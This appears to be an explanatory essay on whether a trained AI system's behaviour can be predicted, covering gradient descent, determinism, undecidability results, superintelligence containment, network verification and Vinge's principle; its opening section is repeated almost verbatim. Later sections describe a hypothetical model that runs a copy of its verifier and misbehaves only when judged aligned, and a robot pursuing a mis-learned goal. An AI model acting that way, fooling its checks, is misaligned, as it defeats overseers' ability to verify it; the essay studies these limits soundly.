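# Can the behaviour of a trained AI system be predicted from its training environment and parameters?

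## What it means to predict a trained system

A trained AI system, such as a chatbot, coding agent or image generator, is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted, and much less on rules that a programmer wrote. Because the system's makers wrote that procedure and it runs on digital computers, one might expect that a person with the right information could calculate in advance what the finished system will do. This is close to a truism in one sense but an unsolved scientific problem in another. Distinguishing the two senses requires some explanation of how training works.

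### How training works

Nearly all current systems are neural networks. A network takes in numbers, which may encode text, pixels or anything else, and passes them through layers of small processing units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, counting some more heavily than others, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers by over 100 experts, describes training as a process that adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. The network's parameters are these weights and a few similar numbers. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) says current networks have "millions if not trillions" of parameters.

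Before a run starts, the developer has to settle several matters. The architecture says how many units there are and how they connect. It does not yet pick out one network: in the terms of *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), it defines a set of networks that share a structure and differ in their weights. The data are the examples to learn from. The objective, or loss, is a formula that turns the network's errors on those examples into a single number, lower being better. Finally, the learning rule says how to change the parameters so that the loss falls, and the usual rule is some form of gradient descent. For every parameter, the computer works out how the loss would change if that parameter went up a little; the list of all these answers is the gradient. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.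 In symbols,

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − r ∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and r for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The program also uses random numbers to set the parameters' starting values and, usually, to shuffle the data. A formula generates these numbers, and a single number, the seed, determines all of them. Turing (1950) noted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that a machine could imitate a throw of dice by using the digits of π, and that an observer could not normally tell the difference. The training specification is everything that fixes a training run: the architecture, data, objective, learning rule, settings and seed.

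Language models go through several training runs in sequence. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller and more specific dataset, such as instructions paired with good replies. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model acts in an environment, such as a conversation or a programming task with automatic checks, and receives a score rather than a correct answer to copy. The learning rule then makes high-scoring actions more likely. In the common variant that uses human feedback, the scores come from human raters' preferences. The data for this last stage do not all exist beforehand, because the network's actions at one step affect what it learns from at the next. The specification therefore has to include the environment itself, since a list of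 examples would be incomplete.

A few developers publish almost all of a model's specification. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 16 billion parameters, whose developers released the training code, configurations, data mixtures and a saved copy of the model from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a similar release, with reproducible versions of all the training datasets that anyone can download and audit. These releases are exceptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and an outsider who wants to predict a leading commercial model usually lacks most of its specification.

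### From one weight to many

The smallest possible case shows what a successful prediction of training would look like. Take a network with one weight w, and let the loss be half the squared distance between w and a target a. The gradient is then w − a, and gradient descent becomes

w(t+1) = w(t) − r(w(t) − a).

Subtract a from both sides, and the distance from the target turns out to shrink by the same factor, 1 − r, at every step. After t steps it has shrunk by that factor t times over, so

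w(t) = a + (1 − r)^t (w(0) − a).

With a = 2, r = 0.1 and w(0) = 0, the weight is 0.2 after one step, 0.38 after two, 0.542 after three and about 1.30 after ten. Carrying out the ten updates gives the same number as putting t = 10 into the formula. Reaching step one million takes a million updates, but evaluating the formula takes only about 25 multiplications, by repeated squaring, and shows that the weight equals 2 to more than 45,000 decimal places. The formula is a shortcut, a way to learn the result of a computation with much less work than carrying it out.

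It also yields facts that no single run would reveal. For any learning rate between 0 and 2, the weight settles at the target. For any rate above 2, it moves further away with each step unless it started exactly there. Predicting where the weight settles does not require knowing its starting value, but predicting its value at the tenth step does.

Now put two weights in a row, so that the network multiplies its input first by u and then by v, and let training push the product uv towards a. With half the squared distance as the loss again, the updates are

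u(t+1) = u(t) − r v(t)(u(t)v(t) − a)

and the same with u and v exchanged. Each weight's step depends on the current value of the other, and the distance from the target no longer shrinks by a constant factor, so the trick that solved the first case fails. The starting point matters too. If both weights start at zero, neither ever moves. With a = 2 and r = 0.1, a start at 0.1 for both leads to about 1.41 for both, and a start at −0.1 leads to about −1.41. Those two finished networks have opposite parameters and compute exactly the same function.

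Real networks have these features on a vast scale. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe the dynamics of training as nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional, with a subtle dependence on settings such as the learning rate. Exact solutions do exist for pared-down cases. One covers the two-weight chain enlarged to whole layers without any nonlinear function between them, provided that the steps are infinitely small, the inputs have a very simple statistical structure and the starting weights line up with the task. Nobody has a formula of this kind for a network of practical interest, and Simon and colleagues call the prospect of a theory that follows individual parameters in such a network "all but hopeless". (That nobody has found a formula does not prove that none exists; proofs of impossibility are a separate matter, and concern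 somewhat different questions.)

Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of predicting a trained network to complexity rather than opacity. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write. Physicists and biologists have to infer governing equations from observations, but engineers write the equations that govern training. Every weight, gradient and loss value can be measured at every step, and experimenters can repeat a run with one thing changed. They propose looking for regularities in coarse aggregate quantities, as physicists do for a gas. Nguyen agrees that networks and their training are "in principle fully specified", but still calls them "black boxes", because we can see an object's structure and still not understand its inner workings. The disagreement between them seems to me largely about wording.

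## What it means to predict a trained system

A trained AI system, such as a chatbot, coding agent or image generator, is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted, and much less on rules that a programmer wrote. The system's makers wrote the procedure, and it runs on digital computers, so one might expect that a person with the right information could calculate beforehand what the finished system will do. That expectation is close to a truism in one sense, but in another it describes an unsolved scientific problem. Distinguishing the two senses requires some explanation of how training works.

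### How training works

Nearly all current systems are neural networks. A network takes in numbers, which may encode text, pixels or other data, and passes them through layers of small processing units loosely resembling nerve cells. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it, counting some more heavily than others, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers, calls the strengths of the connections between units weights, and describes training as a process that adjusts them when the network makes mistakes. The network's parameters are its weights and a few similar numbers. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) puts the number of parameters in current networks at "millions if not trillions".

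Before a run starts, the developer has to settle several matters. The architecture says how many units there are and how they connect. It does not yet pick out one network: in the terms of *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), it defines a set of networks that share a structure and differ in their weights. The data are the examples to learn from. The objective, or loss, is a formula that turns the network's errors on those examples into a single number, lower being better. Finally, the learning rule says how to change the parameters so that the loss falls, and the usual rule is some form of gradient descent. For every parameter, the computer works out how the loss would change if that parameter went up a little; the list of all these answers is the gradient. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.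 In symbols,

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − r ∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and r for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The program also draws the parameters' starting values at random and usually shuffles the data. A formula produces these random choices, and a single number, the seed, fixes all of them. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, remarked that a machine could imitate a throw of dice by using the digits of π, and that an observer could not normally tell the difference. The architecture, data, objective, learning rule, settings and seed together make up the training specification, meaning everything that fixes a training run.

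Developers train language models in several successive runs. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as instructions paired with good replies. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model acts in an environment, such as a conversation or a programming task with automatic checks, and receives a score rather than a correct answer to copy. The learning rule then makes high-scoring actions more likely. In the common variant that uses human feedback, the scores derive from the preferences of human raters. This last stage matters for prediction because the training data do not all exist beforehand. The network's actions at one step affect what it learns from at the next, so the specification has to include the environment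 itself, not just a list of examples.

A few developers publish almost all of a model's specification. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a language model with 16 billion parameters, whose developers released the training code, the configurations, the data mixtures and a saved copy of the model from every major stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a similar release, with reproducible versions of the training datasets that anyone can download and audit. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. An outsider who wants to predict a closed commercial model lacks much of its specification.

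### From one weight to many

The smallest possible case shows what a successful prediction of training would look like. Take a network with one weight w, and let the loss be half the squared distance between w and a target a. The gradient is then w − a, and gradient descent becomes

w(t+1) = w(t) − r(w(t) − a).

Subtract a from both sides, and the distance from the target turns out to change by the same factor, 1 − r, at every step. After t steps that factor has applied t times over, so

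w(t) = a + (1 − r)^t (w(0) − a).

With a = 2, r = 0.1 and w(0) = 0, the weight goes to 0.2, then 0.38, then 0.542, and is about 1.30 after ten steps. Carrying out the ten updates gives the same number as putting t = 10 into the formula. For step one million, the first method takes a million updates, while the formula takes about 25 multiplications, by repeated squaring, to show that the weight equals 2 to more than 45,000 decimal places. The formula is a shortcut, a way to learn the result of a computation with much less work than carrying it out.

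It also yields facts that no single run would reveal. For any learning rate between 0 and 2, the weight settles at the target. For any rate above 2, it moves further away with each step, unless it started exactly at the target. Predicting the weight after ten steps requires its starting value, but the less exact prediction of where it settles does not.

Now put two weights in a row, so that the network multiplies its input first by u and then by v, and let training push the product uv towards a. With half the squared distance as the loss again, the update for u is

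u(t+1) = u(t) − r v(t)(u(t)v(t) − a),

and the update for v is the same with u and v exchanged. Each weight's step depends on the current value of the other, and the distance from the target no longer changes by a constant factor, so the trick that solved the single weight fails. The starting point matters too. If both weights start at zero, neither ever moves. With a = 2 and r = 0.1, a start at 0.1 for both leads to about 1.41 for both, and a start at −0.1 leads to about −1.41. Those two finished networks have opposite parameters and compute exactly the same function.

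Real networks have these features on a vast scale. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes training dynamics as nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional, with a subtle dependence on settings such as the learning rate. Exact solutions exist for simplified cases. One covers the two-weight chain enlarged to whole layers, provided that there is no nonlinear function between the layers, the steps are infinitely small, the inputs have a very simple statistical structure and the starting weights line up with the task. No such formula is known for a large practical network, and a theory that tracks its individual parameters seems "all but hopeless" to Simon and colleagues. This does not prove that no formula exists, which would require an impossibility theorem.

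Simon and colleagues write, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." Researchers studying many other complex systems have to infer the governing equations from observations, but engineers write the equations for training a network, and every weight, gradient and loss value can be measured at every step. On this view, the central challenge is complexity rather than opacity, and the way forward is to look for regularities in coarse aggregate quantities, as physicists do for a gas. Nguyen agrees that networks and their training are "in principle fully specified", but still calls them "black boxes" because people can fail to understand how a structurally transparent object works. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. The claim of full transparency holds only for people who have the specification, and a complete record of a run exists only once someone has paid for the run.

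### Determinism and predictability

The classical picture of perfect prediction comes from the French mathematician Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture. He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that was able to analyse all these data. Nothing in the future or the past would be uncertain to it. Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon. Laplace wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from it. He held that the path of a molecule of air is as lawful as the orbit of a planet, and that the two look different only because of our ignorance.

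The demon illustrates determinism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines roughly as the view that, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go afterwards. Determinism does not imply that anyone can predict what will happen. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting data can ruin a forecast even though every step follows a law. Prediction does not require determinism either. A casino cannot predict one spin of a roulette wheel but can estimate its annual takings, and it could do so even if the wheel were truly random. The entry concludes that, for finite predictors inside the world, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

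A trained system's behaviour can be predictable in principle or in practice. It is predictable in principle if the specification or the parameters fix it and some procedure can compute it, however much time and computing power that takes. It is predictable in practice if a predictor can compute it to useful accuracy with the information, time and computing power available. Determinism guarantees that the behaviour is fixed, but not that a procedure can compute it. For some questions about programs, no general procedure can compute the answer, even though the answer is definite.

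Digital computers come much closer to Laplace's picture than the weather does. Turing observed that such a machine moves between distinct states, so a small physical disturbance does not grow into a large one, although this does not protect against a change to a stored digit. He also observed that anyone with the machine's table of rules can predict it by having a second computer follow the table. The result of any finite training run can therefore be predicted by carrying out the same arithmetic in the same order on another machine, but this takes as much computation as the original run. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation, and that it is a fallacy to assume that a mind which knows a fact also knows all its consequences. In the same way, someone can have a training specification without knowing what the training will produce.

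Any proposed method of prediction should therefore be compared with training the system and running it. A method is worth having if it gives the answer sooner or at lower cost, or if it covers more cases than anyone could run.

### Where the predictor stands and how much detail is wanted

How hard it is to predict a system's behaviour depends on what information the predictor has. Before training, the predictor has only the specification, and the alternative to prediction is to carry out the whole training run. Prediction at this stage is the most ambitious kind, and few people attempt it. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the science of AI, argues that researchers describe in great detail how a model behaves after training but rarely claim anything about it beforehand. After training, a predictor with access to the parameters can try to deduce behaviour from them,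 and the alternative is to run the network on the inputs of interest. A predictor without that access, such as an ordinary customer, can only extrapolate from observed behaviour.

Astronomers predicted the return of Halley's comet first from the record of its past appearances and then from the mechanism of its motion. Laplace recounts that Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as the same comet and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Clairaut then calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn and, after "immense calculations", put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. His equations narrowed the prediction from a window of months to something nearer a date, but required much more work.

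Extrapolation from behaviour can also fail completely. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. He did not prove that this was impossible, and nothing required the program's replies to be regular, whereas training rewards a network for responding to similar inputs in suitable ways. In the same paper, he expected that the teacher of a learning machine would be largely ignorant of what went on inside it but still able, to some extent, to predict its behaviour.

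The two remarks are compatible because they concern predictions at different levels of detail, or grain. The finest-grained predictions give the exact output, such as the wording of a reply. Predictions of averages and rates, such as the share of arithmetic questions a model gets wrong, are coarser. Predictions of broad dispositions are coarser still. The dispositions that matter most here are values, which are stable dispositions to favour some outcomes over others across many situations. For example, a model has a value in this sense if it reports its own mistakes whether or not anyone is likely to notice them. Calling this a value does not imply that the system experiences anything.

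Coarse predictions are usually easier than exact ones before training, but they can be harder once the parameters are known. Before training, developers can use scaling laws to estimate a large model's average loss from smaller runs, whereas its exact reply to a given question depends on the whole training run. After training, running the network once on a prompt is enough to determine its output, but a claim about the model's values covers situations that nobody has tried, and there are too many to try. If a model distinguishes 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of a hundred tokens.

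### What neither the specification nor the parameters contain

Turing wrote that predicting a machine requires knowing its initial state and its input signals. His example was a wheel that clicks round through three positions. A lever can stop the wheel from outside, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. A small table describes this machine completely, but the table can't be used to predict when somebody will pull the lever.

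The parameters of a deployed AI system fix its response to every possible input. More exactly, a language model's parameters fix the probability of each possible next token, and the surrounding software usually draws from these probabilities at random. The parameters do not fix which inputs will arrive. Users write some of these, and the developer supplies others, including a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that precede each conversation. Nguyen points out that models now also call external tools, whose results become further input. Two companies can deploy identical parameters and get noticeably different behaviour. Predicting what a system will do in the world therefore partly means predicting the people, texts and programs that will supply its input, and even complete knowledge of its training is not enough to do that.

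A forecast of a system's behaviour can itself be an input to the system. The philosopher Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, considers a device designed to act against any prediction of its behaviour that is revealed to it. Such a device is physically possible. An example is a lamp that stays dark when it receives the message "it will light" and lights when it receives "it will stay dark". Nothing about the lamp is random or unknown, and an observer who keeps the prediction private can easily predict what it will do. A prediction announced to the lamp fails because the announcement changes the lamp's input. A language model that reads published forecasts of its own behaviour need not act against them, but they become part of the input on which its behaviour depends.

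## What computability and complexity theory rule out

Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. This is known as the halting problem. Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own text, runs for ever if the procedure predicts that it will stop, and stops if the procedure predicts that it will run for ever. Either prediction would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

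Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no procedure answers every instance of it correctly. Rice proved in 1953 that any yes-or-no question about a program's input and output behaviour is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it ever outputs the letter X. Questions about a program's text, such as how long it is, are easy to answer.

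### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied these results to AI. For any program and input, one can write a second program that runs the original in isolation and then harms people. The second program does harm exactly when the original stops, so a procedure that could decide whether any given program will harm anyone would also solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can strictly contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human minds, and that any practical check will sometimes be wrong.

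Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reach the same result for alignment, by which they mean whether a system really carries out its intended objective, in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that designers have a computable "judge function" that classifies any output, given the input, as acceptable or not. Even with such a function, no verifier can decide for every AI model whether all its outputs would be acceptable. A model could contain a copy of the verifier, run it on the model's own code, and produce an unacceptable output only if the verdict was "aligned".

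*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), replies that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers care about particular ones. A program that prints one harmless line and finishes is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. In an essay for an AI risk contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that people make reliable calculators even though no general method can decide whether a program will always behave like one.

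The reply is right, except that questions about a single program can also be undecidable if it can run any program it receives as input. No procedure can determine, for every input, whether such a universal program will stop. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would be universal in this sense, with input as complex as the state of the world. CSER answer that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this will be easy, since language models can already simulate any program when they have external storage to write to.

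Whether the theorem applies to a system depends on how much the program it runs affects the system's behaviour. A coding agent may run any script that its users supply and still be unable to delete their backups, because it lacks the access rights. We can then predict that the backups will survive without knowing whether the script stops. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the theorem does not apply to systems whose harmful behaviour is independent of the arbitrary programs they might run.

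### Finite networks and exhaustive checking

A trained network by itself carries out a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, and then stops, so it is not a universal machine. If its inputs are L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and the number of possible outputs is also finite because computers store numbers with fixed precision. With unlimited time, one could run the network on every input and answer any question about its behaviour that can be settled by testing inputs one at a time. The network is therefore predictable in principle, and the halting problem is no obstacle. Melo and colleagues describe alignment in this case as decidable but intractable.

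With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, as before, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is only a few pages of text. A computer that had checked 10^18 of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. No improvement in hardware could make checking them all feasible. But someone who only wants to know how often a model errs doesn't need to check every prompt, and can estimate the rate by sampling or perhaps from the weights.

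When a language model writes a reply, the surrounding software calls the network once for each token and stops after a maximum number of tokens. An agent program adds an outer loop that calls the model repeatedly, feeds back the results of tools and may keep notes in files. If neither the number of rounds nor the storage has a limit, the combined system can run indefinitely, and exhaustive checking is no longer guaranteed to work. Melo and colleagues point out that the developers of some reasoning models deliberately extend the looping by suppressing the marker that ends the model's thinking and inserting the word "Wait".

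Real agents run on computers with finite memory. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it has taken more than 2^M steps without stopping and has received no new input, it must have repeated a state, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. Whether such a machine stops is therefore decidable in principle. The check needs only a second machine with room for a copy of the first and an M-bit counter, not the much larger computer that Melo and colleagues say it would need. The main obstacle is time, because even for one megabit of memory the count may run to 2^1,000,000, a number of about 300,000 digits.

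They propose building AI systems that always halt, for example with a counter that forces a final state after a set number of steps. They hold that this makes alignment and other properties decidable. A fixed limit on steps does make them decidable, because a program that stops within a million steps can read only a limited amount of input. But a guarantee of halting is not enough without a fixed limit. For example, a program could receive a number n, run some other program for n steps, and misbehave only if the other program has stopped by then. It would halt on every input, but a general method for telling whether such programs ever misbehave would solve the halting problem.

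Melo and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the need for prediction. The designer passes every output through the judge function and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. The resulting system provably satisfies the judge function whatever the underlying model does, but it requires extra computation and loses some usefulness. The remaining difficulty is writing a judge function that captures what people want, which Melo and colleagues leave as an open problem.

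### How hard it is to verify a network

Checking every input is the crudest way to prove that a network never does something. A better method works for the many networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given choice of which units are on, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which standard algorithms can handle. If the network has n such units, there are at most 2^n cases to check, even if its inputs vary continuously.

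*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether any input within given linear limits leads a network to an output within given linear limits is NP-complete. An example is deciding whether any position of a nearby aircraft leads a collision-avoidance network to give the all-clear. A proposed input can be checked quickly by running the network once, but no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that none exists.

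They then built a solver that puts off splitting into cases for as long as it can, and tried it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10^90 cases, but the solver never had to nest its case distinctions anywhere near 300 deep. In about 11 hours in total, it proved that 42 of the networks would never output "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder straight ahead. In about 110 hours, it proved another property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. In one network, it found an input for which the advice differed from the lookup table the network was meant to reproduce, a fault that simulations had also revealed.

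NP-completeness is thus a poor guide to how long a particular check will take. But a method that works for 300 units may be useless for a language model with billions of parameters. Katz and colleagues could prove that slight changes to any possible input never alter the output much, but only for small networks. Even with faster solvers, somebody would still have to write the property as limits on numbers. That is possible for "clear of conflict", which is one of the aircraft network's five outputs, but nobody knows how to do it for "deceives the user".

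### How hard it is to predict where training goes

On training itself, *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to find a point where gradient descent stops. Given a function on a bounded region, a step size and a tolerance, the task is to find any point from which the next step would make less difference than the tolerance. Such a point always exists, and checking a candidate takes a single step. The paper proves that finding one is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD ∩ PLS, for which nobody has an efficient algorithm. An efficient algorithm would also overturn an assumption used in cryptography. The result holds even with only two parameters, each between 0 and 1.

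This theorem is considerably weaker than a proof that nobody can foresee the end of training. The problem is hard only when the tolerance is exponentially small. With a coarser tolerance, gradient descent finds a stopping point efficiently in any number of dimensions, and practical training runs stop long before reaching such extreme precision. If the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl), the problem is easy at any precision. The theorem also concerns the search for some stopping point, whereas someone predicting a training run wants to know where that particular run will go.

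*On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) comes closer to that question. It considers a learner that starts with all its weights at zero and goes through a fixed list of examples over and over, updating after each one. The paper proves that deciding whether the learner's first weight will ever become positive is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. One such problem is deciding which player has a winning strategy in a generalised form of chess.

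The proof uses training to carry out a computation. A weight of +1 stands for "true", −1 for "false" and 0 for a value not yet computed. Short, specially chosen sequences of examples copy a value from one weight to another, erase it, or combine two values as a logic gate would. One pass through the full list of examples evaluates a whole circuit, makes the first weight positive if the circuit has produced a certain result, and then copies the circuit's output back to its input for the next pass. The construction works for a simple linear classifier and for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs.

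In the case of the linear classifier the loss is convex, so the best weights are easy to find, and the learner's weights do approach them. Chatziafratis and colleagues describe the process as nearly converging when "viewed from afar" and astonishingly complex up close. The same run is thus easy to predict at a coarse grain and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to predict in full detail. Everything depends, too, on examples that somebody has designed to act as logic gates and presents in a fixed order. Ordinary training data serve no such purpose and usually arrive shuffled. That does not prove that ordinary runs are easy to predict, but the theorem gives no reason to think that they are as hard as the designed ones. (How far real runs magnify small disturbances is a separate question, and an experimental one.)

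### Is there a faster way than running it?

The learner in that theorem may spend an astronomically long time going through its list. A practical training run has a fixed number of steps, T, so it is more useful to ask whether any method can find the run's result in far fewer than T steps.

No single method can predict the output of every program much faster than running it. Suppose a method takes any program and any T and reports what the program will have output after T steps, while using far fewer than T steps itself. Then a program can be written that runs this method on its own text, with the same T, and outputs the opposite of the forecast. Because the method is fast, the program finishes before step T, and the forecast is wrong. This program is the verifier-fooling model of Melo and colleagues with a time limit added. It needs no endless loops or infinite memory, so the limit on prediction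 also applies to real, finite computers. It applies to training too, because training examples can encode any computation. A method that predicted every training run far faster than carrying it out could also predict every program far faster than running it, allowing for the overhead of translating programs into examples.

Arguments of this type, called diagonal arguments, show that every method fails on some program, but not that any single program defeats every method. A second method can predict the fooling program above by running the first method and reversing its answer. The formula for the one-weight network is also still a shortcut, and the diagonal argument doesn't affect it because the formula covers only that network.

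The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a stronger claim, which he calls computational irreducibility. He holds that many individual systems, including some with very simple rules, allow no shortcut, so the only way to learn the outcome is to go through every step. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a related argument, drawing on Turing and on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will be irreducible and unpredictable. But a system can be easy to predict on nearly all the inputs it will meet even if some questions about its behaviour on other inputs are undecidable. Irreducibility in Wolfram's sense would have to be proved separately for each system, and nobody appears to have proved it for a training run of practical interest.

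Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, makes a similar claim about trained networks without appealing to these theorems. He imagines a device that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if it passes 120 tests, we have no evidence about whether its next answer will be right, because the only theory of the device is the table itself. He argues that a large neural network is in the same position, because the only theory of it is a list of billions of weights, and the only way to use the list is to simulate the network on the input in question. In his view, no deduction can establish a general property of the network, since a tiny change in the input might change the output completely.

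For small networks this is false. Katz and colleagues took five inputs to one of their aircraft networks and proved that, for three of them, no change up to the largest size they tested would alter the network's advice. Each proof covers infinitely many inputs that nobody ran. Worden may well be right about current practice for large networks, but his argument does not show that this practice cannot change. The length of a network's full list of weights does not prove that no shorter description would suffice for a given purpose. His table is a special case because he stipulates that it has no structure. Trained networks, however, respond sensibly to inputs that were not in their training data, which a table without structure could do only by luck.

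Abbe and Sandon (2020), *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, studied networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters using only part of the data at a time, in this case a single example. They proved that a network trained this way can emulate any efficient learning algorithm and match its accuracy almost exactly. A theory that predicted the outcome of every such training run would therefore have to cover every efficient way of learning from examples. However, the network has to start from weights specially constructed to make the emulation possible, whereas developers normally start from random ones. The theorem does not imply that ordinary training turns a network into an arbitrary algorithm.

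Complexity theory sometimes makes prediction easier as well as limiting it. In the same work, Abbe and Sandon studied a task in which each input is a string of +1s and −1s and the correct answer is the product of the entries at certain hidden positions, chosen at random. They proved that gradient descent does essentially no better than guessing on this task if it uses the whole dataset at every step and the gradients contain a little noise. This holds for any network of reasonable size, any starting weights and any reasonable number of steps. Anyone who knows the theorem can therefore predict the outcome of such a run without carrying it out.

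Another impossibility result limits which neural networks developers can make. According to the University of Cambridge, Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that for some problems, networks that are both accurate and stable exist, but no algorithm can produce one, however much data or computing power is available. Antun explains that building such a network would require perfect information, which even very accurate data never provide. The theorem does not make the networks that algorithms do produce any harder to predict.

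### Foreseeing the actions of a more intelligent system

Some writers argue that prediction fails because a weaker mind cannot foresee what a stronger one will do, a reason that has little to do with computing time. They often call this Vinge's principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. For example, anyone who could foresee a chess master's every move could play those moves and be just as good. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a trade-off between predictability and intelligence, in that if a less intelligent system can easily predict what another will do, the other is not so intelligent after all.

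This claim is convincing when someone has to predict exact moves using their own judgement. It does not hold for a predictor who has the program and enough time. A poor player could find a chess engine's next move by working through its code on paper, without understanding why the move is good. In practice, the obstacle is again the amount of computation required.

The principle also fails for predictions about outcomes rather than individual moves. A spectator who could not guess a single move can be nearly certain that the master will beat a beginner. This matters for safety because people mostly want to know what an AI's actions will lead to, and have little need to predict each action. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Alfonseca and colleagues quote, advises that nobody should let an advanced AI out of confinement under any circumstances. Justifying that advice would require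 that people be unable to foresee whether the AI's actions will do harm, not just which exact actions it will take.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss this objection using the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. We can expect its next move to bring it closer to winning because we know that winning is its goal. They reply that we lack this knowledge for AI systems in general. If a system's goal is only a summary of what it tends to do, then knowing the goal already requires predicting the behaviour. If the goal is something the system learned in training, it may differ from the one intended. They imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze and starts painting the floor red once it has access to paint. Programming goals in directly would solve the problem, but the most promising systems do not have such goals. This is a fair reply to anyone who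 takes an AI's goals for granted, but it does not restore Vinge's principle. Our confidence in the chess master rests on a long record of games and on rules that define winning. Comparable evidence about an AI's values is hard to obtain, and it would still be hard to obtain if the system were less intelligent than we are.

Their main argument is meant to show that not even a specialised method could predict a highly intelligent system. They claim that no intelligent system can know with certainty the result of its own deliberation before it has deliberated, because the result depends on weighing the reasons. If a fairly simple method could predict whether the system's actions will be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply it to itself and know in advance how its deliberation would turn out. That would contradict the first claim, so they conclude that no such method exists.

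The first premise is partly right, because a system that could always compute its own decision early could then do the opposite, which is the diagonal argument again. But the conclusion does not follow. A system behind the output filter of Melo and colleagues can know for certain that no output rejected by the judge function will get through, without knowing what it will decide. A guarantee about the range of possible outcomes therefore does not require predicting the deliberation. The argument also assumes that the method of prediction is simpler than the system. An outside predictor with a copy of the parameters and the same inputs can run the copy first, though this takes as much computation as running the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for a predictor more complex than the system, but they worry that it might be intelligent enough to need a predictor of its own.

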